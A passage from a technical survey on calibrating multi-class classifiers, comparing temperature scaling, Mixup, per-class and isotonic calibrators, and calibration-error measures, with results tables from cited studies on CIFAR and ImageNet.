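The proof concerns a training example labelled A that lies in the overlap of classes A and B. With a finite training set, many such examples have a small neighbourhood that contains no training example of class B. The network is confident in A at the example and, by the second assumption, throughout the neighbourhood, but half of the new inputs that fall there belong to B.

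At a low temperature, A gets almost all the probability. At a high temperature, the classes become equally likely, and B gets about $1/K$. No temperature in between gives B much more, because its logit is close to those of the wrong classes and the probability left over from A is split among all of them. The log loss is therefore at least about $\log K$ whenever B is the true class, while the true probabilities would give a loss of only $\log 2$.

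As the training set grows, these neighbourhoods shrink as fast as their number increases, so together they cover a fixed fraction of the overlap. Adding up the loss over all the overlapping classes gives the bound.

### Training on blended examples

In theory, Mixup avoids this problem by training on blended examples. A point in the overlap lies between examples of A and examples of B, so training includes many blends there that carry both labels. The network must therefore give both classes a substantial probability. Chidambaram and Ge prove that, without temperature scaling, the divergence stays below a constant regardless of the number of classes or how much they overlap.

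This guarantee also assumes, among other things, that classes which don't overlap are far apart. It requires blends of $d+1$ examples for inputs with $d$ dimensions. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so each blend would combine 3,073 images. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that ordinary Mixup, with two images per blend, is enough in practice.

They tested this on artificial data with two classes and on three image datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. To make the image classes overlap, they paired them up and relabeled a share of each class's training images as its partner class. The table shows the log loss on test data, next to the loss from giving every class the same probability.

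| Data | K | Equal probabilities | Plain training, then temperature scaling | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, little overlap | 2 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Artificial, almost complete overlap | 2 | 0.69 | 4.30 | 0.82 |
| SVHN, no labels changed | 10 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| SVHN, half changed | 10 | 2.30 | 4.18 | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10, no labels changed | 10 | 2.30 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, half changed | 10 | 2.30 | 5.95 | 1.77 |
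| CIFAR-100, no labels changed | 100 | 4.61 | 5.50 | 2.46 |
| CIFAR-100, half changed | 100 | 4.61 | 8.02 | 3.54 |

Mixup would have the lower loss in all but one of these comparisons even if the temperature were well fitted. The exception is the artificial data with almost complete overlap, where the reported loss is 4.30 with temperature scaling and 0.82 with Mixup. A very high temperature gives every class the same probability, which would bring the loss on these data down to about 0.69. A well-fitted temperature should do about as well or better, so the experiment is flawed because the fitted temperature must have been far from the best one.

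The image results support the same conclusion. Temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 8.5% to 9.4% in all nine image experiments, although the networks and the amounts of label noise differed widely. A temperature of about 1.1 would have this effect on a network whose loss comes mostly from confident mistakes. The fitting procedure probably stopped too early each time, so the table exaggerates the advantage of Mixup.

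Calibration was also unusually poor, because Chidambaram and Ge trained the networks without the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as data augmentation and weight decay. On CIFAR-10 with unchanged labels, the ECE after temperature scaling was 22.6%, compared with an average of 1.2% for the convolutional networks in the previous section.

Other experiments found the opposite ranking after temperature scaling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, report that Mixup usually makes a network harder to calibrate afterwards. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, measured the ECE of a 101-layer ResNet with both kinds of training:

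| Dataset | K | Plain, before scaling | Plain, after scaling | Mixup, before scaling | Mixup, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4.30% | 0.58% | 2.20% | 1.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 14.33% | 1.82% | 5.77% | 2.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 4.03% | 1.62% | 5.49% | 1.93% |

Before temperature scaling, Mixup lowered ECE on two of the three datasets, but after scaling, plain training had the lower ECE on all three. Bouniot and colleagues also tested their own version of Mixup, which blends similar images more strongly than dissimilar ones. After scaling, its ECE was 0.47%, 1.11% and 1.06%, lower than plain training in each case, so changing the training can still improve calibration when temperature scaling is also used.

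These results weaken the practical case for replacing temperature scaling with ordinary Mixup, but they don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the divergence and not the ECE.

### How well the assumptions fit real networks

Chidambaram and Ge checked part of the first assumption on networks trained like those in their experiments. On the CIFAR-100 training images, the top logit averaged 18.6 and the second-highest 5.5, a gap of 13.1. The theorem requires a gap of 4.6 on every training example, and these figures are only averages. Some widely used networks probably do not meet this requirement. For example, the ResNet-50 with an average confidence of 40% on ImageNet test images is unlikely to be more than 50% confident on every training image.

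For the second assumption, Chidambaram and Ge moved away from each training image in 500 random directions and found that the average logit gap barely changed. But random directions mostly lead to noisy versions of the same image, not to new photographs. They call this only an initial attempt to justify the assumption.

They did not test the flat tail, on which the growth with K depends. When a photograph could show either of two dog breeds, a network can give both breeds high logits and all other classes low ones. The next table uses the photograph example again, with 1,000 classes and a top logit of 10. In the first row, all other logits are 0, as before. In the second, the true alternative on each ambiguous photograph has a logit of 8. Both rows use the temperature with the lowest log loss.

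| Logit of the true alternative | T | Confidence, clear | Confidence, ambiguous | Probability of the alternative | Divergence, ambiguous | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.025% | 3.60 nats | 0% |
| 8 | 0.99 | 96% | 85% | 11% | 0.48 nats | 19.6% |

The higher logit ranks the alternative above the 998 impossible classes, and the divergence falls by almost 90%. The confidences now also differ in the right direction. But the ECE rises from zero to 19.6%, because the network is much too confident on the ambiguous photographs. One temperature still doesn't fit both kinds of input. Ranking the networks by ECE alone would put the less informative one first.

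The theorem therefore explains how a failure can arise in real networks, but not how large it will be. In these networks, logit gaps vary between inputs, so confidence can provide some information about ambiguity, and likely alternatives can receive noticeably more probability than the unlikely classes. Without a value for $c$, the theorem also gives no minimum error for a network with 1,000 classes.

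### When annotators disagree

The overlap theorem assumes that each label is drawn at random from the true probabilities. Many datasets instead record the majority vote of several annotators, which hides the ambiguity. If 70% of annotators see a dog in a blurry picture and 30% see a cat, the recorded label is "dog", and a network that is 99% sure of "dog" looks well calibrated.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting the temperature to majority-vote labels makes it too low. The paper considers a group of ambiguous inputs on which the network predicts the majority class with more confidence than the share of annotators who chose it. With majority-vote labels, every prediction in the group is correct, so raising the network's confidence always lowers the log loss on the group, which favors a lower temperature. With the annotators'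 actual votes, the loss is lowest when the confidence is near the share who chose the majority class, about 70% here, which requires a higher temperature.

Tao and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10H, which adds about 51 human labels to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They used half the images for calibration and half for testing. They computed the ECE against human judgment by repeatedly drawing one annotator's label per image and averaging the results. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 with 97.3% accuracy. The Brier score in the last column is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the share of annotators' votes for each class.

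| Correction | Labels used for fitting | T | ECE against annotators | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 4.97% | 0.120 |
| One temperature | Majority vote | 2.03 | 4.29% | 0.112 |
| A temperature for each input | Majority vote | Varies | 4.40% | 0.113 |
| One temperature | One random annotator per image | 3.14 | 1.45% | 0.111 |
| One temperature | All votes | 3.18 | 1.51% | 0.110 |

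Better labels reduced the ECE by about two thirds, while a more flexible correction with the old labels did not help. One vote per image from a random annotator was enough, because such votes have the right class frequencies on average. The Brier score hardly changed, so the probabilities as a whole improved much less than the ECE did.

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) found a similarly small effect with three other ResNets on CIFAR-10H. The best temperature for the annotators' votes was 1.26 to 1.32 times the one fitted to single labels, but using it improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003. The average improvement was 0.079 on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People disagree far more often on that task than on the CIFAR-10H images.

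Temperature scaling can improve a model's calibration against single labels while moving its predictions further from the annotators' votes. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), temperature scaling cut one text model's ECE from 19.3% to 7.9% but increased the divergence between its predictions and the annotators' votes from 0.490 to 0.528. Both measures improved for another model in the same comparison.

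Extra annotations are expensive, so Tao and colleagues also tried a substitute. They measured the average probability the network gave to classes other than the majority label, then spread that much probability evenly over all classes in each label. On CIFAR-10H, this lowered the ResNet-50's ECE to 1.57%, nearly as low as with real votes. For a transformer on skin images with simulated annotators, this average was a poor estimate of how much the annotators disagreed, and the substitute lowered the ECE only from 17.0% to 15.5%, compared with 7.1% using the simulated votes.

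### Label ambiguity in ImageNet

CIFAR-10H has ten classes and ChaosNLI has three, so these experiments can't show how the bias changes with hundreds of classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a lot of ambiguity, but estimates of the amount vary with the method.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images with trained annotators. They found more than one valid class in 33.3% of the images and none in 3.8%, and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. Earlier efforts had found several valid classes in 11.0% to 21.6% of images. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) gives a lower figure. Its five raters disagreed on 8.8% of the validation images, but they saw only images that an automatic search had flagged as possible errors. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators who judged labels one at a time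 accepted another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of images. They were much less confused when they could compare the labels side by side, so part of that figure comes from judging each label separately.

Some of this ambiguity closely resembles the overlap in the theorem. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", which Volkov and colleagues treat as equivalent. Other images show several objects, such as one officially labeled "computer mouse" that also contains a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. The official label often depends on the search query that found the image, and the classifier isn't given that query.

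The choice of labels also affects measured calibration. The supervised models' accuracy rose by 0.05 to 1.2 points with the new labels and without the images that have no valid class. Their confidence stayed the same, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy shifted by that amount, which is noticeable when the ECE after temperature scaling is only 2% to 4%.

However, a list of valid classes does not give their probabilities. Annotators might split evenly between two valid labels, or 95 to 5. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) has the data closest to actual votes. Five people judged each of 24,889 images, but they could accept several labels for the same image. It is also unclear whether the bias towards low temperatures occurs on ImageNet, since its official labels are not majority votes among all 1,000 classes. Testing this might not require 51 votes per image. If the CIFAR-10H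 result holds for more classes, it would be enough to fit the temperature on one label per image, from a randomly chosen annotator who must pick a single class.

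## Why calibrators with parameters for each class run out of data

Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every class, so if a network gives "wolf" too much probability and "husky" too little, no temperature corrects both. The obvious remedy is a separate correction for each class. One-versus-rest calibration gives each class its own binary calibrator, while vector and matrix scaling give each class its own coefficients for adjusting the logits. Either way, most of the information for fitting the husky correction has to come from pictures of huskies, and an ImageNet calibration set contains about 25 of them.

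### One binary calibrator per class

One-versus-rest calibration fits a separate binary calibrator for each of the K classes. For "husky", it takes the probability that the network gave to "husky" on every calibration image and labels the image 1 if it shows a husky and 0 if it doesn't. The calibrator then estimates how often images with a given probability show a husky. With 25,000 ImageNet images, each calibrator has about 25 positive examples and 24,975 negative ones. The shortage of positives matters more than the imbalance, because discarding most of the negatives would balance the two groups but still leave only about 25 huskies.

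Berta and colleagues apply eight binary calibrators in this way in CalArena. One of the oldest is histogram binning, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into, say, ten bins. It replaces every probability in a bin with the share of the bin's calibration images that belong to the class. With 25 positives per class on ImageNet, each bin has an average of 2.5. If the top bin for "husky" holds 16 images and 14 of them are huskies, the calibrator returns 87.5%, with a standard error of about 8 points. Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) averages over many choices of bins, but it still uses the same 25 positives.

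Isotonic regression determines the steps from the data by fitting the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error. Suppose six images, in order of increasing probability, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The labels go down after the second image, so the method averages the second, third and fourth labels and returns 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. Any image that scores below the lowest-scoring husky in the calibration set gets a husky probability of zero. A new picture of a husky has a 1 in 26 chance of scoring below all 25 huskies in the calibration set, so about 4% of test images would get a probability of zero for their true class. Their log loss would be infinite unless the software sets a minimum probability.

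Platt scaling avoids these extremes with a smooth S-shaped curve. It converts the class's probability $p$ to log-odds, $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and returns

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_k s+c_k)}}$$

Class $k$ has only two parameters to fit, the slope $a_k$ and the intercept $c_k$. Beta calibration, a close relative, has three. Twenty-five positives can estimate two or three parameters more reliably than they can estimate ten bins, but the fitted curve may have the wrong shape.

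### Combining the outputs

The K calibrators work independently, so their outputs rarely sum to one. The usual remedy is to divide each output by the total. With 1,000 classes, this step can greatly distort the probabilities, because many tiny outputs add up to a substantial total.

Suppose that for every class, 5 of the 25 positives fall in the lowest bin along with nearly all the negatives. The calibrator then returns about 0.02% for every image in that bin. An image whose top class gets 98% also gets 0.02% for each of the other 999 classes, which adds up to about 20%. Dividing by 1.18 to make the probabilities sum to 1 lowers the confidence from 98% to 83%, even if the network had practically ruled out the other classes. Isotonic regression suffers less from this because it can separate very small probabilities from small ones and return zero for the smallest.

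Dividing by the total keeps the classes in the same order, but the separate calibrators may already have changed that order. Suppose the network gives "wolf" 48% and "husky" 44%. If 2 of the 5 calibration images in the relevant "wolf" bin were wolves, the "wolf" calibrator changes 48% to 40%. If 4 of the 6 images in the "husky" bin were huskies, the "husky" calibrator changes 44% to 67%. The prediction then switches from "wolf" to "husky" based on 11 images. The switch is an improvement if the network really is biased toward "wolf", but otherwise it is noise.

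### Scaling the logits class by class

Guo and colleagues tested vector scaling alongside temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each logit its own multiplier and intercept, so $z_k$ becomes $v_kz_k+b_k$. Matrix scaling replaces the whole logit vector $z$ with $Mz+b$, where $M$ is a K × K matrix, so the new logit for "husky" can depend on the original logit for "wolf". Both methods then apply the softmax.

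| Dataset | Vector scaling parameters, 2K | Calibration images per parameter | Matrix scaling parameters, K(K+1) | Calibration images per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 250 | 110 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 25 | 10,100 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 12.5 | 1,001,000 | 0.025 |
| ImageNet-21K | 20,900 | 12.5 | 109,212,950 | 0.002 |

The intercepts of vector scaling show how overfitting happens. Fitting them to minimize log loss makes the average predicted probability of each class equal to that class's share of the calibration set. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. If a random split puts 20 pictures of huskies in the calibration set and 30 in the test set, vector scaling lowers the predicted probability of "husky" on the test set when it should raise it.

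Dirichlet calibration is matrix scaling applied to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, with a penalty on large intercepts and large off-diagonal entries of $M$. The penalty discourages corrections that mix classes unless they clearly improve the fit to the data.

### Results with fewer examples per class

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* tested these methods in their standard form. The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over related models except in the last two rows. The text datasets, DynaSent and Yahoo Answers, show how the methods perform with plentiful data.

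| Dataset and models | K | Examples per class | No correction | One temperature | Histogram binning | BBQ | Isotonic | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent, RoBERTa | 3 | 3,720 | 16.12 | 12.07 | 1.05 | 1.64 | 1.71 | 14.66 |
| Yahoo Answers, RoBERTa | 10 | 1,400 | 19.59 | 12.39 | 3.41 | 5.00 | 1.92 | 16.47 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 100 | 50 | 6.04 | 4.65 | 9.56 | 9.63 | 5.33 | 4.91 |
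| ImageNet, ResNets | 1,000 | 25 | 15.26 | 2.65 | 7.49 | 8.41 | 3.05 | 2.77 |
| ImageNet, ViTs | 1,000 | 25 | 4.40 | 4.09 | 6.59 | 6.64 | 3.60 | 4.31 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 1,000 | 25 | 1.96 | 1.89 | 7.16 | 8.31 | 2.35 | 1.63 |
| ImageNet-21K, MobileNetV3 | 10,450 | 25 | 12.34 | 8.69 | 5.50 | – | 2.00 | 2.52 |
| ImageNet-21K, ViT-B/16 | 10,450 | 25 | 6.27 | 8.92 | 7.89 | – | 2.14 | 2.38 |

Histogram binning is far better than a single temperature when there are thousands of examples per class, but with 50 or 25 it often leaves the network worse calibrated than no correction. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the study also varied the size of the calibration set for one network, a ResNet-101 on ImageNet. The one-versus-rest methods did poorly with few images and became competitive only with a large set, while temperature scaling did equally well with any number.

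Beta calibration has no bins, yet its ECE averages 7.5% on the four ImageNet ResNets, about the same as histogram binning, so bins are not the only cause. For ResNet-50, nearly all of the error is underconfidence. Its average confidence after beta calibration is 69.3%, but its accuracy is 80.6%. Dividing by an inflated total would lower confidence in this way.

Isotonic regression does much better. On ImageNet, its ECE is 0.4 to 0.7 points lower than temperature scaling's for four of the six model families, so not every one-versus-rest method fails with 1,000 classes. Results also vary a lot within families. Isotonic regression lowers ResNet-50's ECE to 1.23% but raises ResNet-18's from 2.71% to 3.87%.

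The one-versus-rest methods also cost accuracy, which temperature scaling never does. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, in percent:

| Model | No correction | Histogram binning | BBQ | Isotonic | Vector scaling | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.77 | 66.65 | 68.34 | 69.24 | 69.81 | 68.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.85 | 78.49 | 78.13 | 80.47 | 80.93 | 80.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.04 | 79.06 | 80.38 | 80.63 | 81.00 | 81.01 |
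| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 57.34 | 56.05 | 57.25 | 59.54 | 59.80 | 31.10 |

Histogram binning lowers the accuracy of the networks trained on ImageNet labels by 1.3 to 3.1 points, which would rule it out for someone who has spent months gaining a point. Isotonic regression lowers accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and vector scaling changes it by less than 0.3 points in either direction.

Vector scaling's ECE is 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than temperature scaling's for five of the six ImageNet families. The study attributes this to overfitting and reports that the test ECE of a ResNet-50 got worse as the fitting went on. More calibration images did not help vector scaling on the ResNet-101.

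Overfitting can't explain the text results, though. On DynaSent, vector scaling has six parameters and 11,160 calibration examples, and it includes temperature scaling as a special case, yet its ECE is 2.6 points higher than temperature scaling's. After temperature scaling, one RoBERTa model still has an average confidence of 90.9% and an accuracy of 77.7%, but minimizing log loss should leave a much smaller gap. Incomplete fitting would explain both results. The study based its code partly on Guo and colleagues' public implementation of temperature scaling. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports that this implementation had a convergence fault, which has since been fixed. The calibration errors reported for these text models after temperature scaling are therefore probably too high as well.

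Dirichlet calibration has an ECE of 3.59% on the ResNets and 32.03% on the CLIP models. On the CLIP models the optimization diverged, and accuracy collapsed along with calibration. The log loss is convex in the entries of $M$ and $b$, so a suitable optimizer can always reach a log loss on the calibration set at least as low as that of the original network. The divergence therefore shows that the method needs careful tuning when K is large, but it is little evidence about the shortage of data.

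### Why vector scaling wins on ImageNet-21K

On ImageNet-21K, vector scaling reduces the ECE to 2.52% and 2.38%, far lower than temperature scaling does. Isotonic regression does slightly better. Yet these methods have no more data per class here than on ImageNet. Vector scaling has 12.5 calibration images per parameter on both datasets.

The difference probably comes from the networks, which classify only 15.4% and 19.2% of the test images correctly before correction. Vector scaling and isotonic regression more than double both figures. A per-class correction can do this only if the network strongly favors some classes over others, and when a bias is that large, even a noisy estimate from 25 images removes much of it. The comparison with temperature scaling therefore depends on accuracy as well as confidence, because temperature scaling adjusts only the confidence of the original predictions,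 most of which are wrong, while vector scaling replaces many of them with better ones.

CLIP shows a milder version of this. It did not learn the classes from ImageNet's labels, so a per-class adjustment can help it more. On ImageNet, vector scaling raises the accuracy of the three CLIP models by about 2.5 points and gives them a slightly lower ECE than temperature scaling does. On CIFAR-100, however, it raises one CLIP model's accuracy from 62.3% to 67.8% but leaves its average confidence at 59.0%, so the ECE is 8.7%, compared with 2.2% for temperature scaling.

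### The case for more flexible corrections

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues show that even very simple data can require a more complicated correction than temperature scaling. They therefore argue against staying with temperature scaling just to avoid overfitting.

Their example has two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions, and a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the inputs as its logit $x$. The logit then also follows a normal distribution within each class, with means $m_+$ and $m_-$ and standard deviations $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$. By Bayes' theorem, the true log-odds of the positive class are the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, plus a constant for how common the classes are. Each log density contains a squared term, so the result is quadratic:

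$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)}=ax^2+bx+c,\qquad a=\frac{1}{2\sigma_-^2}-\frac{1}{2\sigma_+^2}$$

The squared term vanishes only when the two standard deviations are equal. Temperature scaling can change $b$ but leaves $a$ and $c$ at zero. Platt scaling can also change $c$.

For example, suppose the classes are equally common, and the logits have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the positive class, and mean −2 and standard deviation 2 in the negative class. The formula then gives $a=-0.375$, $b=2.5$ and $c=-0.807$.

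| Logit | Classifier's probability | True probability | Temperature that would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | None |
| 2 | 88.1% | 93.7% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 96.1% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 91.0% | 2.16 |

The classifier is underconfident at a logit of 2 and overconfident at 4 and above. The true probability falls as the logit rises from 4 to 5, because the negative class is more spread out and produces a larger share of the extreme logits. A correction that always rises with the logit cannot reproduce this fall.

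With K classes, the same calculation gives each class its own quadratic function of all K logits. When the spread of the inputs is the same in every class, the squared terms cancel and matrix scaling is exactly right. Otherwise the full correction has $K^3+K^2+K$ parameters, just over a billion for ImageNet. Berta and colleagues fitted it only for two classes, where it has three parameters. On 104 tabular datasets, it was the only method to beat every other one by a statistically significant margin.

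The argument shows that temperature scaling can have the wrong form even for well-behaved data. A better form helps only if there are enough examples to fit it.

### Penalties that grow with the number of classes

A penalty on large corrections lets a flexible method stay close to a simple one unless the data speak clearly for a change. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* adds the following term to the loss for vector scaling:

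$$\frac{0.01}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v_k-1)^2$$

This penalty pulls every multiplier towards 1, its value when there is no correction. Together with a loss based only on whether the prediction was correct, the penalty cut the ECE from 2.77% to 1.67% for ResNets and from 4.31% to 2.02% for ViTs. The study made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed. Unlike the old version, the new one also improved with more calibration images. The same changes did not help Dirichlet calibration on CLIP, where the ECE rose to 67.65%.

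Structured matrix scaling, which Berta and colleagues propose, starts by fitting a single temperature. If $z$ now stands for the logits after that step, the method replaces each $z_k$ with

$$z_k+v_kz_k+\sum_{j\neq k}M_{kj}z_j+b_k$$

and minimizes the log loss on the $n$ calibration examples plus three penalties:

$$\frac{K}{n}\sum_k b_k^2+\frac{K}{n}\sum_k v_k^2+\frac{K(K-1)}{n}\sum_{k}\sum_{j\neq k}M_{kj}^2$$

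If all the new coefficients are zero, the method reduces to temperature scaling. The penalties shrink as the calibration set grows, and the penalty on corrections that mix classes rises with the square of K. The weight of that penalty is 0.018 on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images, and about 2 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with 25,000 images, it would be about 40. Structured vector scaling leaves out $M$.

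Dirichlet calibration does the opposite and weakens its penalty as the number of off-diagonal entries grows. Berta and colleagues tried both directions on 33 datasets, and penalties that rose with the number of parameters generally worked better. They also tuned the weights, but the tuned weights did no better than the simple ones above on 32 datasets held out from the search.

The next table shows how much each method changed the log loss on test images, so negative numbers are improvements. LeNet-5 is a small network from 1998, and DenseNet is a later convolutional design.

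| Network and dataset | One temperature | Vector | Structured vector | Matrix | Dirichlet | Structured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | −0.023 | −0.076 | −0.073 | −0.077 | −0.076 | −0.080 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | −0.134 | −0.266 | −0.219 | +8.204 | +0.166 | −0.273 |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | −0.961 | −0.958 | −0.967 | +28.982 | +1.075 | −0.970 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | −0.035 | +0.007 | −0.037 | – | – | – |
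| ResNet-152, ImageNet | −0.047 | −0.015 | −0.049 | – | – | – |

Plain matrix scaling works on CIFAR-10, with 45 calibration images per parameter, but fails completely on CIFAR-100, with only half an image per parameter. With so few images, matrix scaling can probably fit the calibration set almost perfectly by making its coefficients enormous, which produces extreme confidence in wrong answers on new images. The penalties prevent this. On ImageNet, plain vector scaling gives a higher test loss than a single temperature for both networks. Because vector scaling can always match the single temperature on the calibration set, its higher test loss is much clearer evidence of overfitting than the small differences in ECE.

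The penalties don't make up for missing calibration data. On ImageNet, structured vector scaling improves on a single temperature by only 0.002. Its penalty on each squared coefficient has a weight of 0.04, while a typical class accounts for a thousandth of the average log loss, so the coefficients can barely change. For LeNet-5 on CIFAR-100, the penalty is too strong, and plain vector scaling works better than the structured version. Berta and colleagues did not run any form of matrix scaling on ImageNet because it would need more than a million parameters.

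They also tested the methods on tabular data, in 1,365 experiments with seven types of model on 65 datasets. Structured matrix scaling lowered the log loss by 0.021 on average and a single temperature lowered it by 0.015, while plain matrix scaling raised it by 0.064 and made it worse on almost half the datasets. Dirichlet calibration lowered it by 0.009, but with a fixed default regularization strength. Its inventors recommend searching for the best strength on each dataset, which would have been very slow in so many experiments. One-versus-rest isotonic regression raised the average log loss by 0.189, mainly because it predicts some probabilities of zero, although it did slightly better than a single temperature on the Brier score.

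### Isotonic regression for all classes together

Other work keeps the flexibility of isotonic regression but changes how it combines the classes. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (Arad and Rosset, 2025) addresses the division by the total. In the usual procedure, each function is the best fit before the division but may no longer be a good one afterwards. The paper's first method, NA-FIR, includes the division in the fitting, so it optimizes the probabilities the user will see. The second, SCIR, recasts the problem as isotonic regression on cumulative probabilities with two input variables. Both methods consistently improved log loss and ECE on text and image datasets. Including the division should help with inflated totals, but each class still has the same number of examples.

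"Never decreasing" has no single obvious meaning for a function that turns K numbers into K others. Brenier isotonic regression, proposed in 2026, addresses this by requiring the function to be the gradient of a convex function. For one variable, this is the same as never decreasing. Temperature scaling also satisfies this condition, as a function of the logits. The condition restricts the shape of the correction without reducing the number of dimensions, so with 1,000 classes the method would still have to learn from calibration images that lie far apart.

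Sharing one function among all the classes addresses the shortage more directly. IRM, an isotonic method from the same 2020 work as ensemble temperature scaling, pools every class-image pair. On ImageNet this gives 25 million examples, of which 25,000 are positive, while a separate calibrator for each class has only 25 positive examples. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports an ECE for IRM of 1.31% on the ResNets and between 0.68% and 1.08% on the other ImageNet model families. IRM changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

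But pooling takes a lot of computation. Fitting IRM took 34 minutes for a ResNet-50 and almost two hours for a ViT-B/16, compared with about a minute for one-versus-rest isotonic regression. ImageNet-21K would produce 2.7 billion pairs, and the available implementation ran out of memory. A shared function also treats "wolf" and "husky" alike whenever they have the same probability, so it cannot correct a bias towards either one.

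## How the choice of measure changes which method wins

Most of the comparisons so far use the ECE, but other measures can rank the same methods differently, and the differences can be extreme with 1,000 classes. In CalArena, one correction improves the ECE of ImageNet classifiers by 2.84 points while lowering their accuracy by 73.73 points. The rankings depend on what each measure counts and how the number of classes affects it.

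### What the ECE counts

Even a perfectly calibrated network gets an ECE above zero on a finite test set. If a bin holds $n$ images and the true accuracy there is $p$, the observed accuracy differs from $p$ by about $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ on average. At an accuracy of 80%, the average difference is 1 percentage point with 1,000 images and 6.4 points with 25. These chance errors add up across the bins in the ECE.

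In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of estimating calibration error for two-class models on data where they knew the true error. Most of the methods that fit and measure on the same examples, as the binned ECE does, overestimated the average absolute gap in 69% to 98% of trials.

This noise matters for the best results on ImageNet. A perfectly calibrated network would have an expected ECE of about 0.6% on 25,000 test images if 15,000 of them fell in the top one of 15 bins, with 97% accuracy, and the other 10,000 were spread evenly over the remaining 14 bins. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports values between 0.43% and 0.55% for its best method on five of six ImageNet model families. Errors that small may be only sampling noise, and a difference of 0.1 points between two such methods is weak evidence of which is better calibrated.

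Changing the bins does not solve the problem. The same study found similar values with bins that hold equal numbers of images.

The binned ECE also favors corrections that use bins themselves, as Berta and colleagues warn in CalArena. They compared 19 corrections and the uncorrected model on 832 two-class tabular experiments. Histogram binning with equal-mass bins ranked first by ECE and last by Brier score. One likely reason is that histogram binning returns only about ten different values, so its predictions fall into fewer of the ECE's bins, and each of those bins has more examples and less noise.

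### Checking each class separately

Class-wise ECE uses the probabilities of all classes, not just the top one. It computes an ECE for "husky" from the probability the network gave to "husky" on every test image, does the same for each other class, and averages the results.

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* argues that class-wise ECE works poorly when K is large, because it mostly measures whether the tiny probabilities are right. With 25,000 test images balanced across 1,000 classes, an accurate network gives about 25 images a husky probability near one and the other 24,975 a husky probability near zero. The near-zero bin therefore gets 999 times the weight of the near-one bin.

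The weights are correct, but the gaps in the near-zero bin are also much smaller because the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a network predicts each class for 25 images, always with 95% confidence, and is right 80% of the time. It spreads the remaining 5% of the probability evenly over the other 999 classes, and when it is wrong, the true class is equally likely to be any of them.

| Bin for one class | Share of images | Average probability | True frequency | Gap × share |
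|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near one | 0.1% | 95% | 80% | 0.015 points |
| Near zero | 99.9% | 0.005% | 0.020% | 0.015 points |

The two bins contribute equally here. The network takes any excess probability it gives the top class from the other 999 classes, so the near-zero bin holds 999 times as many predictions, but their average error is 999 times smaller. The near-zero bin dominates only when the errors in the tiny probabilities have another source, such as a small bias towards one class on every image.

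Class-wise ECE has another weakness. With more classes, its value shrinks and each class has fewer images to estimate it from. In the example, it is only 0.03%, although the network is 15 points overconfident. A perfectly calibrated network with 80% confidence would get about 0.013% by chance on the same number of images. With ten classes and 25,000 images, the same 15-point error would give a class-wise ECE of 3%, far above the noise.

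Top-label ECE has an even greater shortage of data. It groups the test images by predicted class, computes the ECE within each group and averages the results. This checks top-label calibration, the stricter rule that Gupta and Ramdas proposed. On ImageNet, each group has about 25 images for 15 bins, fewer than two per bin. If a bin holds a single image with 80% confidence, its gap is 20 points when the prediction is right and 80 points when it is wrong, which averages 32 points even for a perfectly calibrated network. Networks put many images in the top bin, which reduces the noise, but *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* is right that so few images cannot give a reliable estimate. The measure works much better on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class.

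### Checking the whole vector

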